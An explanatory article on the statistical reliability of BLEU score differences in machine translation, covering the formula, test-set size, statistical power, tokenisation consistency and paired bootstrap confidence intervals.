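# BLEU score differences on small test sets: statistical reliability and the use of confidence intervals

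## What BLEU measures and why a score depends on the test set

BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") is a formula for scoring machine translation automatically. It counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with human translations of the same text, called reference translations. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published it in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges, and it became the standard measure in the field. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, checked 345 machine translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found BLEU in 341. COMET, the most common of the newer metrics based on a trained neural network, appeared in 36.

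BLEU scores run from 0 to 100, and one unit on that scale is a BLEU point. Some programs and papers use a scale from 0 to 1 instead, where 0.289 means 28.9 points. Researchers score a system on a test set of source sentences with reference translations, held out from the system's training data. Reference translations cost money, so test sets are often small. If two systems score 30.1 and 29.4 on the same few hundred sentences, part of the 0.7-point gap may reflect a real difference between the systems, and part of it comes from which sentences happened to be in the set.

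### The formula, worked by hand

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and BLEU uses runs of one to four. For each length *n*, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the system's n-grams that also occur in the reference, counted over the whole test set:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_s \text{matches}_n(s)}{\sum_s \text{total}_n(s)}$$

The sums run over all sentences *s*. Matches are "clipped": an n-gram in the output counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output made up of the word "the" seven times over would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference that contains "the". The score combines the four precisions with a penalty for short output:

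$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the precisions, so it is zero if any precision is zero. BP is the brevity penalty, where *c* is the number of words in the system's whole output and *r* is the number in the references. Without it, a system could reach high precision by leaving out everything difficult. Output that is too long gets no separate penalty because the extra words already lower the precisions. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) gives the same formula, with the same four n-gram lengths and equal weights, for scores computed with a recent version of sacrebleu, a widely used scoring program.

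A test set of four short sentences is enough to see the formula at work.

| Sentence | Reference | System output |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | the committee will meet again on Tuesday morning | the committee will meet again on Tuesday morning |
| House | she sold the old house last year | she sold her old house last year |
| Dog | a dog slept under the table | the dog sleeps under the table |
| Prices | prices rose sharply in the spring | prices went up in spring |

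In the House sentence, six of the seven words match. Of the six 2-grams in the output, four match ("she sold", "old house", "house last", "last year"). Two of the five 3-grams match, and only one of the four 4-grams, "old house last year". The wrong word, "her", prevents one 1-gram match but three 4-gram matches. The Dog sentence shows clipping. The output contains "the" twice and the reference contains it once, so only one counts as a match.

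| Sentence | Output length | Reference length | 1-gram matches | 2-gram matches | 3-gram matches | 4-gram matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 8 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| House | 7 | 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Dog | 6 | 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Prices | 5 | 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| **Sum** | **26** | **27** | **21 of 26** | **13 of 22** | **9 of 18** | **6 of 14** |

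The four precisions are 80.8%, 59.1%, 50.0% and 42.9%, and their geometric mean is 0.566. The output is one word shorter than the references, so the brevity penalty is *e* to the power 1 − 27/26, or 0.962. Multiplying the two gives a BLEU score of 54.4.

Each row of the table holds ten numbers: two lengths, four match counts and four totals. The code in sacrebleu's *bleu.py* computes these counts for every sentence, adds them up across the test set and applies the formula to the sums. Because the score depends only on these counts, a program that has stored them can rescore any selection of sentences without translating them again, which makes the resampling methods described later practical.

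### Why BLEU is not an average of sentence scores

When each sentence is scored separately with the plain formula, the Committee sentence gets 100, the House sentence gets 48.9, and the Dog and Prices sentences get 0 because neither has a matching 4-gram. The average is 37.2, while the whole set scores 54.4. Scoring programs often replace a zero match count with a small positive value, which is called smoothing. With the default smoothing in sacrebleu, the Dog sentence gets 32.5 and the Prices sentence 11.5, and the average rises to 48.2, still below the score of the whole set.

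The original BLEU metric sums the numerators and denominators of its n-gram precisions over all sentences before dividing, according to the documentation of NLTK, a software library for language processing. Descriptions of BLEU often get this wrong. For example, *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a study of automatic metrics for interpreting, describes BLEU as sentence scores averaged over a text. Pooling counts and averaging scores can give quite different results. *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025), an entry in an Indian AI competition, reports both figures for the same translations of a set of recordings. The score was 20.9 from pooled counts and 16.6 from averaging the scores for each recording.

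Pooling also changes how much each sentence counts. Cavalin and colleagues show that, for a simplified one-precision version of BLEU, the pooled score is an average of sentence precisions weighted by sentence length, so a 40-word output counts four times as much as a 10-word one. They regard this as a defect and recommend averaging sentence scores instead. That defines a different metric, however, and only one of the papers they checked reported using it.

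The geometric mean makes the score sensitive to a small number of sentences. In the toy set, the Committee sentence supplies five of the six 4-gram matches. If the system had written "gather" where the reference has "meet", an equally good translation, the sentence would lose one 1-gram, two 2-gram, three 3-gram and four 4-gram matches, and the score of the whole set would fall from 54.4 to 35.4. Without the Committee sentence in the test set, the same system would have scored 28.3 on the other three.

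One sentence among several hundred has much less influence than one among four, but 4-gram matches are rare enough in practice for the same effect to occur. Zhang, Vogel and Waibel, in *Interpreting BLEU/NIST Scores* (2004), list the counts for one system on a test set of 878 sentences. In its output, 18,243 of the 28,113 words matched a reference, but only 1,336 of the 25,479 4-grams did, or about one and a half per sentence. A 20-word sentence that matched its reference exactly would contribute 17 of them, about as many as eleven average sentences do.

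Differences between systems also show up mostly in the longer n-grams. Koehn, in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004), compared systems that translated parallel text from different languages into English. The Spanish and Finnish systems differed only modestly in 1-gram precision (62.6% and 56.1%), but their 4-gram precisions were 14.7% and 7.8%, and their BLEU scores were 28.9 and 20.2. The longer n-grams thus influence the score most but have the smallest counts, which vary most from one set of sentences to another.

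How much a match adds to the score also depends on the rest of the test set. One more 4-gram match in the toy set would raise the count from 6 to 7 and the score by about 4%. In the set without the Committee sentence, the same match would raise the count from 1 to 2 and the score by about 19%. The effect of a sentence's length also depends on the other sentences, because the brevity penalty compares only total lengths.

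In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (2008), Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues translated a mix of Arabic newswire and weblogs with a separate system tuned for each genre, and also with one system tuned on both. The single system scored worse on the newswire and worse on the weblogs, yet a full BLEU point higher on the two combined. This could not happen if BLEU were an average of sentence scores with fixed weights. The single system's output was longer than the newswire references required and shorter than the weblog references. In the combined total, the extra words in the newswire, which was easier to match, made up for the missing words in the weblogs.

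### The test set as a sample

A test set of 300 sentences is used to estimate how well a system translates a larger body of text, such as all the news articles or support requests it will have to handle. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The test score is then an estimate of the population score, and it carries a chance error. For two translation systems, the quantity of interest is the true gap, which is the gap they would show on a practically unlimited set of sentences of the same kind. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such estimates, notes that the literature on language model evaluation has mostly reported scores without error bars, as if they were exact.

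Koehn introduces the statistics with a simpler measure than BLEU. A human judge marks each of 100 translations as correct or wrong and finds 30 correct. The best guess for the system's true share of correct translations is 30%, but a different 100 sentences would probably give a somewhat different figure.

The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a measure that averages sentence scores, it equals the standard deviation of the sentence scores divided by the square root of the number of sentences. Here every sentence scores 1 or 0, the standard deviation is 0.46, and the standard error is 0.46 / √100 = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many sentences.

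A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For 100 sentences and a 95% interval, Koehn's table gives a multiplier of 1.98, so the interval extends 9.1 percentage points either side of 30%, from 20.9% to 39.1%. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew their own 100 sentences and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. The calculation assumes that the sentences are drawn independently, and the interval applies only to the kind of text sampled.

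This formula does not work for BLEU because it needs a number for each sentence whose average is the score, and BLEU has no such number. A researcher could compute BLEU for each sentence, average the results and attach a standard error, but in the toy example the error bar would be centered on 37.2 or 48.2, when the score is 54.4. Standard tests on sentence scores have the same problem. For this reason, *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of metrics for computer-generated code, rejects using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired scores, with BLEU. The usual solution is bootstrap resampling, in which a program draws many new test sets from the sentences of the original one and recomputes BLEU from the pooled counts each time.

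Koehn's example can be extended to compare two systems. Suppose the system with 30 correct translations is System A, and System B translated 40 sentences correctly out of a different 100. The gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two shares, which is 6.7 points. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +23 points, so the data are compatible with no difference between the systems.

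The p-value is another way to express the same uncertainty. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the systems did not truly differ. In this example it is about 0.14, so two equally good systems, each judged on its own 100 sentences, would show a gap of 10 points or more in either direction about one time in seven. By convention, researchers usually declare a difference when the p-value is below 0.05.

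Such a rule can declare a difference when there is none, which is a Type I error, or miss a difference that exists. A test that works as intended makes a Type I error in 5% of comparisons between equal systems. Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size. If the true shares were 30% and 40%, a comparison with 100 sentences per system would detect the gap only about a third of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take roughly 360 sentences per system. A non-significant result on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equal.

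Judging both systems on the same sentences makes the comparison much more precise. Some sentences are hard for almost any system, because they are long or full of rare names, and a test set with many of them lowers both scores, but this shared difficulty largely cancels out in the gap between them. In Miller's formula for averages, the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error) equals the sum of the two systems' variances minus twice their covariance, a measure of how far their scores rise and fall together from sentence to sentence. Suppose Systems A and B translated the same 100 sentences, and both were right on 28 of them, only A on 2 and only B on 12. The shares are still 30% and 40%, but the standard error of the gap falls from 6.7 to 3.6 points, and the 95% interval becomes roughly +3 to +17, which excludes zero. BLEU requires resampling instead of this formula, but the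 same reasoning applies, and the benefit should be greatest for two fine-tuned versions of one model, whose outputs tend to be alike on most sentences.

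## How many sentences a test set needs, and which ones

The chance error in a BLEU score difference depends on how many sentences the test set has and where they come from. Koehn could measure both effects directly because he had a test set of 30,000 sentences, or about 900,000 words, far more than most researchers have available. The sentences come from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in 11 languages.

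He also needed systems of different quality, so he trained one translation method on each source language. The test sentences exist in all 11 languages, so the Spanish and Danish systems each translated their own version of a sentence, and he compared both outputs with the same English reference. He treated the score on all 30,000 sentences as the true score, and could then split them into many small sets and count how often a small set gave the right answer.

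### Consecutive and scattered sentences

Koehn split the 30,000 sentences into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences and scored the Spanish system on each. The system scored 28.9 on the full set, but its scores on the blocks ranged from 21 to 37. He then built 100 "broad samples" of 300 sentences, each by taking every hundredth sentence from a different starting point. On these, the system scored between 27 and 31.

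The difference arises because hard sentences tend to occur together. A speech keeps its topic, style and vocabulary for many sentences, so 300 consecutive lines may contain only a few speeches. If one of them is full of unfamiliar terms, the score of the whole block drops.

The block scores covered a range four times as wide as the scores on the broad samples, so their variance was about 16 times as large. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent sentences, so by this rough calculation, a block of 300 consecutive sentences was about as informative on the Spanish system as 19 scattered ones.

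Survey statisticians calculate this loss with a formula that is exact for averages and approximate for BLEU. If the sentences in a block have a correlation of *r* with one another, the variance for a block of *m* sentences is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times the variance for *m* independent ones. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a factor of about 16. In documents of eight sentences, the same correlation gives a factor of 1.35, so 1,000 sentences from such documents would be worth about 740 independent ones. The loss could be larger, since neighbors in a short document are probably more alike than sentences 200 lines apart.

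These figures are for a single system's score. When two systems are compared on the same test set, much of the difficulty they share cancels out. On the broad samples, the Spanish system beat the Danish one in 99 cases out of 100, by up to 4 points, and lost once by 0.07. Koehn did not repeat this comparison on the consecutive blocks, but there is reason to expect clustering to affect score differences too, because some documents are especially hard for one system. *How Much Data is Needed for Reliable MT Evaluation* (Estrella, Hamon and Popescu-Belis, 2007) studied five English-French systems on 15 documents from the Official Journal of the European Communities. Human judges found that the system ranked best overall by every automatic metric did especially badly on the first document, which lowered its average when the test set contained only the first few documents.

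A researcher who can score only 300 of 5,000 held-out sentences should draw them at random or take every sixteenth one, rather than use the first 300 lines of the file. If the systems need whole documents as context, many short documents are better than a few long ones.

### The kind of text

The true BLEU difference between two systems depends on the kind of text, so the test sentences have to resemble what the system will translate. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) includes a checklist that advises researchers to draw conclusions only about the domain they tested. The paper also concludes that reverse-created test data can make BLEU scores inaccurate, because translated text differs from text written directly in a language. In a German-to-English test set, for example, some sentences may have been written in English and translated into German, with the original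 English used as the reference. Koehn points out that in Europarl, both sides of a sentence pair may be translations from a third language.

If the text is of several kinds, the researcher can fix the share of each kind before drawing sentences, which is called stratified sampling. *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) divided a new multilingual dataset into development and test sets this way, balancing both by source language and by domain, such as fiction, dialogue and how-to instructions.

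Test sentences can also be chosen for difficulty. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes test items that the organizers sampled because they were hard to translate. WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose competitions supply many of the field's standard test sets. Hard items make sense when strong systems all do well on ordinary ones. The score difference then estimates the gap between systems on hard text, which may differ from the gap on everyday support requests.

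### How often a small test set finds a real gap

Koehn then compared nine pairs of systems on broad samples of four sizes. For each sample he used the paired bootstrap, which scores both systems on the same resampled sentences. He declared one system better if it had the higher BLEU score in at least 95% of the resamples. The table shows how often his conclusions were correct (before the slash) and wrong (after it).

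| Better and worse system | True gap | 100 sentences (300 sets) | 300 sentences (100 sets) | 600 sentences (50 sets) | 3,000 sentences (10 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Danish | 0.5 | 7% / 2% | 12% / 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Spanish, Portuguese | 1.5 | 33% / 1% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Danish, Greek | 1.6 | 24% | 48% | 74% | 100% |
| Spanish, Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Portuguese, Greek | 2.1 | 38% | 68% | 92% | 100% |
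| German, Finnish | 2.4 | 53% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Greek, German | 2.7 | 65% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Danish, German | 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greek, Finnish | 5.1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages measure statistical power. With 300 sentences, a true gap of 2 points went undetected about one time in three. A gap of 0.5 points went undetected in seven of the ten sets of 3,000 sentences. The right-hand columns are based on few test sets, which probably explains why the figure for the smallest gap falls from 12% to 10% between 300 and 600 sentences.

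The first row also shows a danger of small test sets. With 100 sentences, 9% of the sets gave a significant result for Portuguese against Danish, and about two in nine of those results favored the worse system.

Koehn concluded that 300 sentences, or about 9,000 words, are enough to reliably reach the right conclusion when the true gap is at least 2 to 3 BLEU points, but that 100 might be too few. He warned that these figures apply to his own systems and depend heavily on how similar the systems are.

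### The square-root rule

The standard error of a BLEU score, or of the gap between two scores, should shrink with 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of sentences, as the standard error of an average does. This is because each sentence in a test set of a few hundred moves the score only slightly, and these small effects are nearly additive. A researcher can use this rule to plan a test set of another size.

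Zhang and Vogel, in *Measuring Confidence Intervals for the Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics* (2004), tested how interval width changes with test set size. They used the output of seven Chinese-English systems on 100 documents (878 sentences), with four reference translations per sentence. They drew random subsets of the documents, computed a 95% bootstrap interval for each subset, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The table shows their intervals for one system, which scored 18.4 on the full set, beside the widths that the square-root rule predicts from the full-set width.

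| Share of the test set | Approximate sentences | Measured interval | Predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | ±13.5% of the score | ±13.9% |
| 20% | 176 | ±9.6% | ±9.8% |
| 50% | 439 | ±6.1% | ±6.2% |
| 80% | 702 | ±4.8% | ±4.9% |
| 100% | 878 | ±4.4% | |

The width of the confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences. The interval is about 0.8 BLEU points either side of the score on the full test set and about 2.5 points on 88 sentences. Zhang and Vogel's rule of thumb that doubling the test set narrows the interval by 30% follows from this, since 1 − 1/√2 is 0.29.

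Smaller differences also take more human ratings to detect. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) calculated how many ratings on a 100-point scale are needed to compare two English-French systems reliably. A true difference of 3 points takes 404 ratings, 1 point takes 3,434, and half a point takes 12,498.

### A formula for planning

Wei and colleagues recommend describing an evaluation by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference it can reliably detect. For BLEU, this is the smallest detectable gap in scores, which can be calculated from the standard error in three steps.

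First, write the standard error of the gap as *k*/√*n*, where *k* depends on the systems and the text. Next, take a one-sided test at the 5% level, which matches the 95% rule in the experiments above. It declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Finally, measured gaps scatter around the true gap *g* in a roughly normal distribution, so the probability of passing that threshold is

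$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{k} - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 80% power the expression in brackets must equal 0.84, so the true gap must be 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.49, standard errors. This gives

$$g_{\min} = \frac{2.49\,k}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2.49\,k}{g}\right)^2$$

Koehn does not report the standard error of his gaps, but the detection rates imply one. For the Spanish and Danish systems, a standard error of 0.99 points at 300 sentences reproduces the 65% detection rate in the table, so *k* is 0.99 × √300, or about 17.1. With this *k*, the formula can predict the other detection rates.

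| | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 1.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| True gap 2.0, predicted | 32% | 65% | 89% | 100% |
| True gap 2.0, observed | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| True gap 0.5, predicted | 9% | 13% | 18% | 48% |
| True gap 0.5, observed | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |

The predictions match closely at 100 and 300 sentences. Chance can account for the larger misses, which are in the columns with few test sets, where 96% is 48 sets out of 50 and 30% is three out of ten.

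With this value of *k*, the smallest detectable gap is about 43 divided by the square root of the number of sentences. That is 4.3 points for 100 sentences, 2.5 for 300, 1.35 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 3,000. Detecting a true gap of 1 point takes about 1,800 sentences, and half a point takes about 7,300. A two-sided test, which allows for either system being better, uses 2.80 instead of 2.49. This raises each detectable gap by about an eighth and the number of sentences needed by about a quarter.

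A test set that is too small also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. With 300 sentences and a standard error of 0.99 points, a measured gap must exceed 1.63 points to be significant. If the true gap is 0.5 points, every significant result in favor of the better system overstates it more than threefold. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes this problem across language processing research, where it can distort the literature if researchers publish only significant results.

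### A check on neural systems

The systems in these 2004 experiments used statistical methods that neural networks have since replaced. Card and colleagues estimated the power of BLEU comparisons between neural systems, using four pairs of English-German systems and WMT test sets of 2,000 to 3,000 sentences. For each pair, they swapped the two systems' outputs for one sentence at a time and recorded how much the BLEU gap changed. Swapping the outputs for every sentence would turn a gap of *g* into −*g*, so the individual changes add up to about −2*g*.

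On average, swapping made no difference for 12.5% of the sentences. For the rest, the changes roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, so a few sentences had a large influence. Card and colleagues then simulated many test sets from this model and counted how often a significance test found a difference in the right direction. They concluded that a test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a gap of 1 BLEU point.

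Their model also implies a standard error. If *P*₀ is the share of sentences for which swapping makes no difference and *b*₀ is the width parameter of the Laplace distribution, which averaged 25.8 over the four pairs, then

$$\text{standard error} \approx b_0\sqrt{\frac{1-P_0}{2n}} = \frac{17.1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is the same *k* as in the much older experiments. With it, the planning formula gives 74% power to detect a 1-point gap with 2,000 sentences under a two-sided test, and 83% under a one-sided test. The exact agreement is partly luck, because *k* ranges from about 15 to 20 among the four neural pairs and from about 13 to 18 among Koehn's comparisons. The agreement is still good evidence that about 17 is a sensible starting value for two clearly different systems translating between European languages.

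### Why closely related systems need fewer sentences

*k* is smaller when two systems produce similar output. In the table of detection rates, test sets of 300 sentences detected the 1.5-point gap between Spanish and Portuguese 60% of the time, but the slightly larger gap between Danish and Greek only 48% of the time. These rates imply standard errors of 0.79 points for the first pair and 1.00 for the second. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, so the two systems probably produced similar English and made mistakes on the same sentences.

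Low BLEU scores vary less in absolute terms, so similarity is not the only influence on the standard error. The German and Finnish systems also had a small standard error, about 0.80, although the two languages are unrelated. Their scores were the lowest of the six that Koehn lists. Among the systems that Zhang and Vogel tested, the interval was about ±0.5 points for a system scoring 7.6 and about ±0.9 points for one scoring 24.0.

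Similarity between two systems matters because it reduces the variance of the difference between their paired scores. If the systems' scores are equally variable and have correlation *ρ*, that variance is proportional to 1 − *ρ*, and so is the number of sentences needed. Raising the correlation from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces that number to a third.

For fine-tuned versions of one model, the share of sentences with identical output helps estimate the smallest detectable gap. Suppose that swapping makes no difference for half of the sentences instead of 12.5%, and that the other changes are as large as before. The formula from the neural systems then gives a *k* of 12.9, and the smallest detectable gap at 300 sentences falls from 2.5 to about 1.9 points. If swapping makes no difference for 80% of the sentences, it falls to about 1.2 points. The real figures may be lower, since the outputs that do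 differ often differ by only a word or two. But the true gaps between such versions are often small too, so 300 sentences can still be too few to detect them.

A researcher can estimate *k* with a pilot instead of relying on a general value. Card and colleagues suggest using paired results on validation data, if the validation and test data come from the same source and neither system has trained on the validation data. If a paired bootstrap on *m* such sentences gives a standard error of *s*, a test set needs about *m* × (2.49*s*/*g*)² sentences to detect a true gap of *g*. For example, if the standard error is 0.6 points on 400 validation sentences and the smallest gap that matters in practice is 0.5 points, the test set needs about 3,600 sentences.

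The gap *g* in this calculation should be the smallest one worth detecting. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from the gap observed in a single experiment, because that gap includes chance error.

### More sentences or more references

Money for human translation can buy new sentences or more references for existing ones. An extra reference gives the system more acceptable wordings to match, which makes the score less dependent on one translator's choices. Zhang and Vogel scored one system with one, two, three and four references, and the 95% confidence interval narrowed from about 5.4% of the score with one reference to 4.4% with four.

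By the square-root rule, using four references instead of one narrowed Zhang and Vogel's confidence interval about as much as adding 50% more sentences would have, but it took four times as many translations. Their 878 sentences with four references each required 3,512 translations. Translating 3,512 sentences once each would have narrowed the interval to about 2.7%, so they recommend more sentences with fewer references. Extra references also raise the score. The same output scored 12.0 against one reference and 18.4 against four, so scores from test sets with different numbers of references are not comparable.

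### Studies that suggest smaller test sets

Some studies have concluded that a few hundred sentences are enough. Estrella and colleagues added their 15 documents to the test set one at a time and watched the scores settle. They concluded that about five documents, or 250 segments, were enough to establish the ranking of the five systems, and that about ten documents gave reliable scores. (A segment is the unit in which a test set stores its text, here usually a sentence.)

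Their criterion is weaker than it appears, because they compared scores on part of the test set with scores on all of it, and these converge as the part grows whether or not the full set ranks the systems correctly. Their five systems were separate products, including Systran and Reverso, and may have differed more than versions of one model do. By their own method, the standard error of BLEU would have kept falling noticeably until the set reached 46 to 51 documents, more than three times as many as they had.

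BLEU's agreement with human judges also improves with test set size. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2021) measured how well BLEU scores correlated with human scores on subsets of the 2019 WMT test sets. The average correlation was 0.735 with 100 sentences, 0.783 with 200, 0.804 with 400 and 0.828 with 800. The first doubling gave the largest gain, but the correlation was still rising at 800.

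### What current test sets can detect

Most test sets in use in 2025 and 2026 have between a few hundred and 2,000 items. Andrews and colleagues give the sizes of several multilingual sets that use the same sentences in every language. FLORES-200 covers 200 languages and has 3,003 sentences from Wikipedia, news and travel guides. It is divided into three parts of roughly 1,000 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on one of them. NTREX-128 has 1,997 news sentences in 128 languages. BOUQuET has 1,750 sentences, 889 of them in its test split. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that BOUQuET was available in 275 languages by March 2026.

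The WMT sets have moved from sentences to longer units. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from the company Cohere, describes WMT24++ as 998 mostly paragraph-level segments from 171 documents. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that the 2025 sets had about 37,000 words per language pair in segments of about 100 words, which makes roughly 370 segments. For 2026, *In the Blind* (2026) reports 198 documents for each of 14 language pairs with English as the source, and *North Small Translate* reports about 180 segments in each of the four domains.

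Test sets for languages with few resources are often smaller. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned set of 600 items for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two standardised written forms of Oshiwambo, a language cluster of Namibia and Angola. An earlier internal version had 423 items. Developers may use 420 of the 600 items for tuning. The headline score will come from the other 180, which developers agree not to look at while they build their systems.

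The table applies the planning formula to these sizes, with *k* = 17.1, a one-sided test and 80% power.

| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| NTREX-128 | 1,997 sentences | 1.0 |
| FLORES-200, one part | about 1,000 sentences | 1.3 |
| WMT24++ | 998 segments | 1.3 |
| BOUQuET, test split | 889 sentences | 1.4 |
| WMT26, four domains together | about 720 segments | 1.6 |
| Ongiini-Eval-OW, earlier version | 423 items | 2.1 |
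| WMT25 | about 370 segments | 2.2 |
| WMT26, one domain | about 180 segments | 3.2 |
| Ongiini-Eval-OW, headline score | 180 items | 3.2 |

These are planning figures, and the detectable gap also depends on segment length. The Europarl sentences behind the formula average about 30 words, while a WMT25 segment is more than three times as long and contains several sentences. By word count, the 370 WMT25 segments equal about 1,200 Europarl sentences, which would lower the detectable gap from 2.2 points to 1.2. Neighboring sentences resemble each other, so the true detectable gap probably lies between those two values.

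Short items have the opposite effect. A quarter of the Ongiini items will have one to six words, and an item of three words or fewer contains no 4-gram, so 180 Ongiini items hold less information than 180 Europarl sentences. But BLEU scores for such languages may be low, which would reduce the standard error in points. A pilot with the systems being compared is a better guide than the table.

Scores for parts of a test set are much less certain than scores for the whole set. Küpers labels items by the problem they test, such as negation or idioms, and the 180 headline items will include about nine for each problem. The formula gives a detectable gap of about 14 points for nine sentences, although a normal approximation is hardly valid for so few. Küpers uses these scores to help interpret results and does not rank systems by them.

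Some of the newest test sets cannot support a BLEU comparison at any size. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs in its 2026 competition would have no human reference translations. *In the Blind* proposes a way to build substitutes, called pseudo-references, but a BLEU score against them measures similarity to the substitutes, not to a human translation. For the pairs with human references, WMT encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of translating from scratch. This probably raises the BLEU scores of systems whose output resembles the text the translators edited, and more sentences with references made the same way would not remove that advantage.

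## Computing a confidence interval for the gap, step by step

After choosing a test set, a researcher translates it with both systems, scores the two outputs and computes a confidence interval for the gap. The interval accounts only for chance error from the choice of sentences, not for mistakes in the scoring, so the scoring has to be right first.

### Scoring both outputs the same way

Both scores must come from the same program with the same settings, on the same sentences and against the same references. Tokenisation, the splitting of text into the units that BLEU counts as words, causes the most trouble of any setting. Tokenisers differ in whether they separate a full stop from the word before it or split hyphenated words, which changes the n-grams. Capitalisation matters too, because "Council" and "council" match only if the program ignores case.

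Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, measured how much text-processing choices can change a BLEU score. They processed the references and the outputs of two strong WMT 2020 systems in several common ways, then scored every version with sacreBLEU.

| Processing before scoring | Tohoku-AIP-NTT, Japanese to English | Volctrans, Chinese to English |
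|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| Lowercased | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation normalised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Tokenised | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenised, punctuation normalised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| Tokenised more aggressively, punctuation normalised | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The translations are the same in every row, but the Japanese-English score rises from 25.5 to 27.8, about twice the 1.1-point gap between the two highest-scoring systems for this language pair. No fixed correction would account for this, because normalising punctuation alone added 1.2 points for one system and nothing for the other.

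A confidence interval would not reveal inconsistent tokenisation. If a researcher scored the baseline on plain text and the new model on aggressively tokenised text, the new model would gain about the same advantage in almost every resample, so the interval would probably exclude zero even if the two models had produced identical translations.

Copying a competitor's score from a published paper can lead to this mistake. In nearly 40% of the 2019 and 2020 papers that Marie and colleagues examined, researchers compared their systems with copied scores. A copied score also isn't enough for a paired calculation, because that requires the other system's output for each sentence.

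To make scores comparable, sacreBLEU applies its own tokenisation to ordinary text and prints a signature, a single line that records its settings. The line starts with the name of the metric, and fields like these follow, with vertical bars between them:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | One reference per sentence |
| case:mixed | Capital letters must match |
| eff:no | The score always uses 1- to 4-grams, even if the output is too short to contain the longer ones |
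| tok:13a | The tokeniser, here the default for most languages |
| smooth:exp | The treatment of n-gram lengths with no matches |
| version:2.0.0 | The version of the program |

Scores with different signatures cannot safely be compared. Matching signatures do not guarantee that scores are comparable either, because the signature does not record the test set or any processing of the text before scoring. The scores in the table above all came from sacreBLEU, and they differ because the text was processed differently beforehand. The outputs and references should therefore be plain text, with normal spacing, punctuation and capitals.

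The tokeniser must also suit the target language. In an example from the program's documentation, a Japanese output scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the default treats long stretches of text as single words that rarely match. The program does not detect the language, so it picks a suitable tokeniser for Japanese, Chinese and Korean only if the user names the language pair.

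Finally, each line of both output files must translate the source line with the same number. A stray line break inside one translation shifts every later line and sharply lowers the score. Counting lines can miss the problem, because an extra line in one place and a missing line in another leave the total unchanged. Comparing the last few lines of both files with the references usually reveals the misalignment.

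### The paired bootstrap

Koehn's paired bootstrap counts how often each system wins. Zhang and Vogel used the same kind of resampling to compute an interval for the gap itself, which takes six steps:

1. For each system and each sentence, store the ten counts that the BLEU formula uses (lengths, matches and totals).
2. Draw *n* sentence numbers at random with replacement, where *n* is the size of the test set.
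3. Add up system A's counts over the drawn sentences, and system B's counts over the same sentences.
4. Apply the BLEU formula to each set of sums and subtract one score from the other to get a resampled gap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Sort the resampled gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

The standard deviation of the resampled gaps estimates the standard error of the gap, which the planning formula for test set size uses.

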